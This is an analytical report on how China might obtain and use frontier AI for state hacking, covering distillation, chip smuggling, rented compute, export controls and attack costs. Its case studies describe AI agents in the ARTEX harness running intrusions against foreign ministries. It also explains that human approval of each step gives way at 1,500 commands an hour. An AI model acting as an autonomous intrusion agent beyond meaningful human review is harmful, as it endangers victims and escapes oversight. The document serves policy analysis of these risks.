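Someone who began with a 20 percent estimate and expected 90 percent of thefts to become public should now lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If they expected only 30 percent to become public, they should lower it only to about 15 percent.

Investigators might not recognise a stolen model even when hackers use it against real targets. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort told Infosecurity Magazine that researchers couldn't determine which model had powered an AI-run operation against organisations in Taiwan.

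The distillation campaigns are better evidence that Chinese companies, at least, didn't have stolen weights. Alibaba would have had little reason to query Claude through fraudulent accounts if it could have run Claude on its own servers and read all its reasoning. But an intelligence service that had stolen the weights might keep them from Alibaba, since every extra user would make the theft harder to hide.

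## Access to restricted computing power

A state needs chips to run a model it has stolen or distilled, and thousands more to train its own. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have still used these chips by buying them from smugglers, renting them from data centres abroad, and buying slightly older ones when the US government has licensed their sale.

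Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100 counts as two. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed of the connections between chips, so two stocks with the same H100-equivalent total may not be equally useful.

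### What a follower needs chips for

Pre-training has traditionally been the largest single job. How long it takes depends on how many chips the developer has:

**training time = chip-hours needed / number of chips**

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 57 days. With half as many chips, it would have taken almost four months. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so a developer needs them together in one fast network rather than in small groups spread across different cities.

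Developers also need chips for reinforcement learning and for experiments, many of which fail. Distillation reduces this need by raising the student model's success rate. A student that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs an average of 1,000 attempts for each success, while one that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs only 20. The student still has to make those attempts itself, and distillation saves little or nothing on problems for which the student has no examples.

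Long hacking exercises make reinforcement learning especially expensive. An attempt at a mathematics problem might take 5,000 tokens, while a full attempt at AISI's simulated company network can take 100 million. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question to train R1. AISI estimates that one run of its exercise with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 16 attempts would cost $736. Developers can train on shorter exercises instead, but then the model gets less practice at the long tasks on which open models are weakest.

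Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips slows research as well as training, because developers discover better methods by running experiments. Distillation also requires chips, so chip controls and measures against distillation would reinforce each other.

The third use is operations, in which a state runs many copies of a finished model against real targets. The copies can work separately, so the chips that run them don't all have to be in one place or be the newest type.

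### Smuggled chips

The largest known smuggling case involves Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. It then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. To fool inspectors, the men allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers. Security cameras recorded one of the men and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

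The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers the company bought. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025 and that most of the rest went there too, though they give no figure for the rest. These accusations have not been proven in court. According to Fortune (2026), Supermicro said that the indictment named neither it nor its chief executive. Prosecutors describe the manufacturer's compliance staff as targets of the deception.

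Another large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Singapore and Malaysia are looking into whether chips that passed through Malaysia went on to other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

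Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses such cases to estimate the total. The alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of these, or 89 percent. The count would shrink drastically if both cases collapsed. On the other hand, journalists and investigators probably miss most smuggling. The calculation works roughly like this:

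**smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected**

If half of the 282,000 reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. The total falls to 176,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and rises to 1.4 million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI used a wide range of rates, with a middle value of 25 percent that it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

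Epoch AI made a second estimate from sales within China, where selling these chips is legal, by multiplying the number of vendors that journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell. Combining both methods, it estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

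Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference, but customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on American chips that companies may not sell to China. In describing these reports, Anthropic doesn't say how many chips DeepSeek used or whether it had them in China or rented them abroad. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it trained V3 on H800 chips, a weaker version that Nvidia made to comply with the American limits at the time. That account doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for later models.

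### Rented chips and the gap in the law

American export law has traditionally covered shipments of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip in a Malaysian data centre receives only the results of the chip's calculations, not any of these. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

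In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to chips exported anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in China. This stopped a Chinese company from buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the restriction still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the 2023 rule did not mention renting, so a Malaysian company could apparently buy the same chips and rent them to the same Chinese customer.

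Data centres in Southeast Asia took advantage of this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In one case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth around $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, so it came close to buying them on the customer's behalf.

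Much larger companies have used the same method. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. If the report is right, two of China's richest AI developers don't need to smuggle chips for their most important training runs.

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the gap. The act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but the act had not become law by mid-November.

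BIS then acted without it. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's would take about five months on that many chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be well above it.

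Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. It exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies only with systems for recommending products or content, such as those used by online shops.

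The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already barred some of these arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. In the government's view, data centre operators that believed they were obeying the law may therefore have been breaking it for three years.

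Congress could settle the question of authority. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act has its own provisions on remote access. The package would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months and require a way to track chips sent abroad. Neither chamber had passed the final version, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

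Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but it doesn't count actual rentals. Even the lower limit is slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Cloud providers may know the figure for their own customers, but they don't publish it.

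### Licensed sales

Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips to stay within American limits. It sold China almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before the US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. Smugglers benefited from the restriction, moving over $1 billion of better chips into China in the three months before the US government eased it, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself.

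In January 2026, BIS (2026) began reviewing licences for the H200, a newer version of the H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sells for use in the United States, and buyers must screen their own remote users. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That many chips would have about four times the computing power of those China could make that year.

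China probably received far fewer. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* reported in January that the Chinese government had asked companies to pause their orders while it decided how many domestic chips they would have to buy with each H200. By late November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region the previous quarter.

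### The gap in supply

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much smuggling matters. It says that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or produced itself by the end of 2025, which makes the legal and domestic total about 1.2 million. Smuggling's share of the chips in China is then:

**660,000 / (1.2 million + 660,000) ≈ 35 percent**

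The share would be about 19 percent at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and about 57 percent at the top. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total because it includes capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. One analyst added up the supply and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while a colleague estimated how much Chinese companies' work requires and got 2.8 million. They hadn't shared their numbers beforehand, but the second analyst admits that their errors may have cancelled out.

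| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | 670,000 to 9 million | Foreign capacity that Chinese companies could be renting |
| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.7 million | Legal, domestic, smuggled and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million | Chips needed for the work Chinese companies do |

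All of this is small compared with the American supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI also found that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped chips for Google equivalent to 2 million H100s. If the Institute for Progress is right about Chinese manufacturing, that is roughly eight times what China could produce in all of 2026.

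Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The percentage would halve because Nvidia's output would grow faster than Huawei's, not because Huawei would make less. The comparison assumes that both companies keep to their plans, and it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also covers only new production, so it doesn't show how many American chips are already in China.

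### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

Critics of the controls think they will eventually defeat their purpose. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips. Once those chips are good enough, China will no longer need American ones, and the United States will lose its influence over Chinese AI. Huawei has been expanding. It reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 of that chip and its successor, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But Chinese customers legally received around a million Nvidia chips in 2024, which suggests that most preferred American chips when they could get them.

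Beijing's request to pause H200 orders supports part of the critics' argument, because it makes sense if Beijing sees American imports as a threat to domestic chipmakers. But the request also shows that China can reserve a market for Huawei without American export controls.

Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began. It says Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon and can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Separate American controls on chipmaking equipment add to this shortage. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Both have an interest in the matter, since the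 executive's company would presumably like to buy those chips and Anthropic wants tighter controls.

The disagreement is partly about time. New chip factories take years to build, while the published lag in hacking skill is four to seven months. Over the next year or two, the controls almost certainly take away more computing power from Chinese developers than they add. Over a decade, they could add more than they take away, especially if Chinese engineers solve the problems with memory and chipmaking machines.

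### What it costs to use a model for hacking

Once a state has a model, hardware limits its use much less than it limited the model's training. AISI's estimate of $46 for a 100-million-token attack with GLM-5.2 gives an idea of the cost of a large campaign:

**10,000 runs × $46 = $460,000**

If the advertised price covers the cost of the hardware and a chip rents for $2 an hour, the ten thousand runs would take about 230,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 750 H100s, the most that a foreign data centre may offer Chinese customers without a licence, could do them all in about 13 days. DeepSeek-V3, a small model by today's standards, took 12 times as many chip-hours for its final training run.

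Ten thousand runs are not ten thousand successful attacks, however. GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 of the 32 steps in a simulated network without defenders. Stronger models get further but cost more. IAPS says that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, which would make a full run about $425:

**10,000 runs × $425 = $4.25 million**

At $2 per chip-hour, this is 2.1 million chip-hours, or almost four months on the same 750 chips. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic's prices include its profit. A state could still easily afford it, but would need more chips or more time.

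Using more computing power per attack also brings limited returns. IAPS reports that AISI found a performance improvement of up to 59 percent from a tenfold increase in budget, from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A state with few chips could therefore make short attempts on many weakly defended targets with relatively little loss in performance. It would need the longer runs against a well-defended target, where a half-finished attack may be worthless.

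Searching for new flaws can use far more hardware. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. At $20,000 each, searching 100 important programs would cost a state $2 million, and searching 10,000 programs would cost $200 million, or 100 million chip-hours. IAPS suggests that states with enough computing power could also train specialized systems to find flaws on demand in the software a particular target uses. A shortage of chips would limit a state's search for flaws almost as much as it limits training.

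Rented computing power abroad is better suited to training than to espionage, because an intelligence service would not want to leave its targets and stolen files on servers in another country. For operations, a state needs chips at home, whether made there, imported under licence or smuggled in, but it may not need many. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers of complete servers who stated their stock offered about 1,200 chips on average. CNAS warns that these figures are unreliable, but a single seller who did have that many chips would have enough to run about 66 copies of Kimi K3.

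## How quickly a state can put a model to use

A state gains nothing from a finished model and the chips to run it until its hackers use them against real targets. State adoption is the process of reaching that point, and it includes both access time and adoption time. A state whose services are good at adoption can make up for having laboratories that are behind.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an American company finishes a model today and a Chinese company matches it six months later. The Chinese services need two months to field a model, and the American services need ten:

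**China: 6 + 2 = 8 months**

**United States: 0 + 10 = 10 months**

Chinese hackers would be using a model of this quality two months before American hackers. A follower puts a model to use first if its lag is shorter than the difference between the two adoption times, which is eight months in this example. The real lag is four to seven months, so China would be first only if American services took at least that much longer than Chinese ones to adopt a model.

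The advantage may not last, because a service does much of this work only once. If the American services needed ten months because they had to build a secure server room and write new rules, they might install the next model in one month. China would still need eight months after each American release, which would put it seven months behind.

### From a finished model to an attack

An intelligence service can download an open-weight model in hours, but it needs the developer's cooperation to use a closed one. In *Red Lines*, a study for CNAS, Remler (2026) says he thinks no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse a request from the Communist Party. He points out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. He also says "practical friction slows adoption", but doesn't estimate by how much.

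The service then has to fit the model to its networks and attack tools. Secret networks are usually cut off from the internet, so the service needs its own chips and people to install and maintain the model. It also needs a harness, the software that lets a model act on other computers. ARTEX is an open-source harness developed in China. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it gives a model a way to run commands, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Its documentation suggests that it works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other providers. A service can build such a harness in advance and switch to a better model later with little extra work.

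Operators have to learn what to ask for and when to distrust the answer. Somebody also has to authorise the attacks, which is harder when a model acts much faster than a person. Adam Meyers, a senior executive at the security company CrowdStrike, said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while an attack with ARTEX could exceed 1,500, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports. At that speed, a supervisor who wanted to approve every command would have:

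**3,600 seconds / 1,500 commands = 2.4 seconds per command**

Officials therefore have to approve a whole target or operation in advance and accept that the model may do something they didn't expect. A government that tolerates more risk can give that approval faster, even if its engineers are no better.

Finally, people have to check the model's findings and turn the useful ones into attacks. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, Claude reported passwords that didn't work. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it also produces more findings to check.

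### China's supply of flaws and hackers

Several Chinese arrangements could shorten these steps. Since 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Companies often take longer than that to write a fix, and their customers take longer still to install it, so the government can learn of a flaw while every user is still exposed.

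The rule matters even if China's own models are behind. If a company uses a leading American model to search a product the rule covers, the Chinese government could receive the results two days later without having access to the model.

China also has a large market of private companies that look for unknown software flaws. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a commentary by Nikita Shah of the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this market "thriving—if chaotic" and contrasts it with rigid American supply chains for offensive tools. An agency that buys from many small contractors can buy results from whichever one first learns to use a new model, without waiting for its own staff to learn.

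China's security ministry and military recruit through hacking contests and university courses. Shah estimates that this pipeline includes hundreds of thousands of people. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that China had spent a decade rebuilding its training of hackers and now also has a domestic industry that makes capable open-weight models.

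Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appear to describe a state-backed training platform where hackers rehearse attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. The platform might also produce data for training AI to support such attacks. If so, an agency could test a new model on the platform and practise using it before anyone authorised a real operation.

These arrangements make fast adoption plausible, but none of the accounts includes a measured adoption time. Shah wants the United States to rebuild its cyber agencies, and her case is stronger if China is formidable, though she also warns against exaggerating China's strength. The rule and the contests predate today's models and were designed to help people find and report flaws. An agency may have to change how it works when one model produces more findings than its staff can read.

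### 360's claim of 3,400 flaws

The security company 360 offers an example of a private Chinese company passing AI discoveries to the state. Tulongfeng, one of the two products it unveiled in June, looks for flaws, while the other, Yitianzhen, automates defence. According to OODA Loop's *China’s Mythos Moment*, 360 claimed that its AI had already found more than 3,400 flaws and that Chinese authorities had validated over 100 of them. As a share, that is about:

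**100 / 3,400 ≈ 3 percent**

The other 97 percent may still be valid, since the authorities may not have got to them yet or may have checked only the most serious ones. But some could be duplicates, harmless bugs or mistakes by the model, and the total doesn't show how many. In his OODA Loop article, Emilio Iasiello leaves open whether anyone can verify the figures independently.

Validation by Chinese authorities is also weak evidence for outsiders, since the Chinese state benefits from appearing to have an answer to Mythos. Anthropic, by contrast, named some of the programs in which Mythos Preview found flaws, including OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so their developers could check the findings.

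Even if all 3,400 flaws were real, we could infer little about attacks from 360's total, because it counts only discoveries. For months, Chinese models have been good at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them.

The figure illustrates how checking can slow adoption. If an expert needed a day to check each flaw (a made-up rate), a team of 20 would need 170 working days, or about eight months, to check 3,400. An agency could check only flaws in software its targets use, but it would still need people who can tell which flaws are valuable.

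### Military purchases of DeepSeek models

Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive cyber operations. A purchased product goes through several stages before anyone uses it in an attack, so it is easy to read too much into claims like this.

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
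| Tender | A military office wants a certain kind of system |
| Contract award | The office has chosen a supplier |
| Delivery or acceptance record | The office has received the system |
| Traces on a victim's computers or the attackers' servers | Someone has used the system in an attack |

A tender that mentions DeepSeek and cyber operations may lead to a research prototype or a tool that analyses old malware, or the military may cancel it. Anthropic describes the models as "deployed" for these purposes, but doesn't identify a unit that has used one in an attack.

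Procurement records can also miss some uses of a model, because a military unit or a contractor that hacks for the state can download DeepSeek's weights without buying anything.

### The Vapor Panda campaign

The best evidence that hackers linked to China have used a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October. It describes how a group the company calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike saw the hackers exploit targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days.

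The hackers' control server was sometimes exposed to the internet, which let CrowdStrike see the group's tools, its target files and transcripts of what the AI agents did, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). A human operator gave instructions in Mandarin, for example to extract administrators' passwords. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* explains that the agents worked on several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed.

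CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of the targets, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers installed a backdoor and explored the network after breaking in at nine organisations. The victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East.

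The attacks were probably cheap. CrowdStrike said the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. If these tokens cost as much as in AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, where a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19, the bill would be:

**(1.4 billion / 100 million) × $1.19 ≈ $17**

This estimate leaves out the other agents and the text the models wrote. But even at ten times the price, 200 such intrusions would cost about $33,000, so a shortage of chips would not stop a state from running a campaign like this.

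It is less certain whether a state was behind it. Meyers called the group a nation-state actor. Its choice of targets supports this, because diplomatic files are valuable to a government and hard for a criminal to sell. CrowdStrike says the group has also targeted governments and think tanks since 2021. But Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike's label, "China-nexus", means that the group has links to China, which a private contractor working for itself or for several clients could also have.

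iTnews reports a less flattering view from Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group. He called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. The two descriptions can both be partly right, since a state can hire mediocre hackers. If Nambiar is right about their skill, the campaign says more about what ARTEX and DeepSeek can do for beginners than about China's best services.

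Other users of ARTEX had weaker links to a state or none. Microsoft described attacks by another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, which in several cases gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. An earlier campaign stole data from South Korean financial companies. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page attributes it to an unknown actor, and iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thinks the likely culprit is a single person in China. Google has also seen extortion gangs use the tool. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

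### "Weeks, not years"

Testing Anthropic's claim about adoption speed requires knowing when a model became available and when a state service first used it against a real target. Public accounts rarely include both dates. The Vapor Panda campaign comes closest. Google had seen other groups use ARTEX since late August, and CrowdStrike first saw Vapor Panda use it about seven weeks later, on 17 October. This was also the group's first observed use of AI-driven intrusion tools.

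That supports "weeks", but only for an easy case. The group used a public harness and a commercially available model, so it could skip most of the work of fitting a model to a secret network. It had been hacking similar targets for five years and presumably didn't need new authority. It may have tested the tool for months before CrowdStrike noticed, or started long after the model came out. Seven weeks is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for how long a state takes to fully adopt a model.

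A service that wants to run the strongest available model on its own secret network has more to do. To search broadly for flaws, it would have to compete with Chinese laboratories for scarce chips. Purchasing rules and security checks could add further delays, which are probably part of what Remler means by friction.

Secrecy between agencies could slow adoption too, if the unit with the best model or harness kept it from the others. But Chinese hacking groups seem to share a good deal. Infosecurity Magazine describes them exchanging tools, intelligence and even access to victims' networks. Tom Kellerman of the security company TrendAI thinks this coordination, more than the AI itself, is China's main advantage. Still, a group that shares ordinary hacking tools might not share a model that gave it a unique capability.

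Anthropic discussed the offensive uses of Mythos Preview with US officials when it announced the model, so American services could have gained access with almost no delay. But we can't tell from those talks how soon an American agency used the model in an operation. CSIS describes an American system with rigid supply chains and says cuts to funding, staff and leadership since 2025 have crippled the country's leading cyber agencies. Remler found a similar delay in a related task, the assessment of Chinese models. As of June, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, all of them weeks or months after the models came out.

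The adoption example works only if American services are several months slower than Chinese ones. The evidence makes it plausible that China can field a public model within weeks, but doesn't establish a gap of several months. An estimate of years is clearly too long for hackers who attach a commercial model to existing tools. It isn't publicly known how long either side takes to field a frontier model on a classified network.

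### The draft ban on exporting offensive AI

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed new export rules on 16 October, the day before CrowdStrike first saw Vapor Panda use ARTEX. Their joint notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. China would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

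| Proposed treatment | Technologies or uses |
|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that writes and alters malicious code; AI-assisted network attacks; agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems; models trained on the state's most sensitive data |
| Licence required | AI that helps find software flaws; core technology of the largest or best models |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; models that a Chinese company runs on its own cloud servers abroad |
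| Outside the rules | Technology already in the public domain; foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an API |

The distinction between the first two rows matters most for hacking. Defenders as well as attackers can use a tool that finds flaws, so a company could still export it with a licence. The law firm notes that officials may classify a system by its intended use, including whether it targets critical infrastructure or defence. It isn't obvious how they would classify a general model such as GLM-5.3, which finds flaws, writes exploits and does ordinary programming.

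According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry said foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an API because the technology doesn't leave China. This exception would let Chinese developers monitor foreign customers and cut them off, as American developers already can.

The commerce ministry says the rules are meant to prevent misuse. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes its warning that AI-written malicious code could threaten infrastructure, defence and government systems if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of it. That reason is sincere enough to explain the ban, but it leaves out states, and China's own services could keep using the technology. The rules could also take foreign customers away from developers of offensive tools, making them more dependent on the Chinese government.

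The list covers some technology that no Chinese company has released, so it is not a reliable inventory of what China already has. One of the alternative thresholds for restricted models is 10^26 calculations in training. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest released Chinese models had used about a fifth of that. Similarly, the proposed ban on exporting defence agents shows that officials think such agents are worth protecting, but it does not show that the military has good ones.

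The registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they export any technology on the list, even under contracts signed before October. On the form, they must give the technology, its recipient, its intended use and its secrecy grade, according to ChinaTalk, which thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The government would also learn which companies have technology that foreigners want, including some that its services might not know about.

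### What developers may be keeping at home

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot began holding back hacking abilities or weights before the ministries had settled the rules. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did so with Hy4 in November. Z.ai had taken a milder approach with GLM-5.3 in August, warning organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

Several motives could explain these decisions. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models were reaching a point where they could do real harm. Companies also want to keep selling abroad, and a closed model is easier to charge for than one that anyone can download. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking skills as strategic assets. Companies could notice this and act on it without a government order.

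The companies may have stronger models than the ones they release. Moonshot trained an unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent may have a stronger Hy4 if it removed the functions from a finished model. A Chinese agency could ask for either model, and according to Remler, the company couldn't refuse. There is no public evidence that an agency has asked, and Moonshot's unfiltered version might offer little more than the published one.

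Shah repeats suggestions that China may have built a more scalable and autonomous version of Mythos Preview a few years ago, but she gives no details that could be checked. The claim is hard to reconcile with China's shortage of chips and with the effort Chinese laboratories have put into copying weaker American models, although a secret state programme might not share its results with the laboratories.

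In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined three ways Beijing might handle its first Mythos-level model. In one, the government keeps the full model for itself and lets the public have a weakened version. Four contributors put the chance of this at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. These are guesses made before the draft rules and the reduced releases, which fit this scenario better than the summer's open releases did.

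Another of the stories suggests that caution could slow everyone except the spies. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to be blamed for releasing it, and most Chinese companies wait months for access. Meanwhile, the security ministry searches for flaws it can exploit abroad. The incentive in this fictional story is realistic, because an official who approves a public release risks visible damage at home, while a secret operation against a foreign ministry may never become public.

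Irene Zhang, who gave the 45 percent estimate, argues that Beijing could hide a model more easily than the secret factories and cities it built during the Cold War. Outsiders can't tell from satellite pictures which chips a data centre contains or what they are running. She sees the researchers as the harder problem, because China has few people who can build such a model, many of them have worked or studied abroad, and the government may not trust them with its secrets.

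## How much time the routes save, alone and together

Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month American lead rests on a chain of claims, and its critics attack different parts of the chain:

1. Chinese laboratories are several months behind American ones.
2. They would be further behind without distillation and restricted American chips.
3. The United States and its allies can cut off most of both.
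4. Cutting them off could therefore produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Even if the first three claims are true, they show only that the lead would grow. Estimating how much it would grow requires knowing how many months each kind of help saves, and Anthropic gives no calculation.

### Whether China is behind at all

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent.

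Percentages like these say little about time. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, attributes the 2.7 percent to Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. As on CAISI's ability scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, but the zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters prefer its answer:

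**1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56 percent of the time**

If Arena had added 1,500 points to every model's score, the votes would be the same but the gap would be 1.3 percent.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though Artificial Analysis had since changed its methods.

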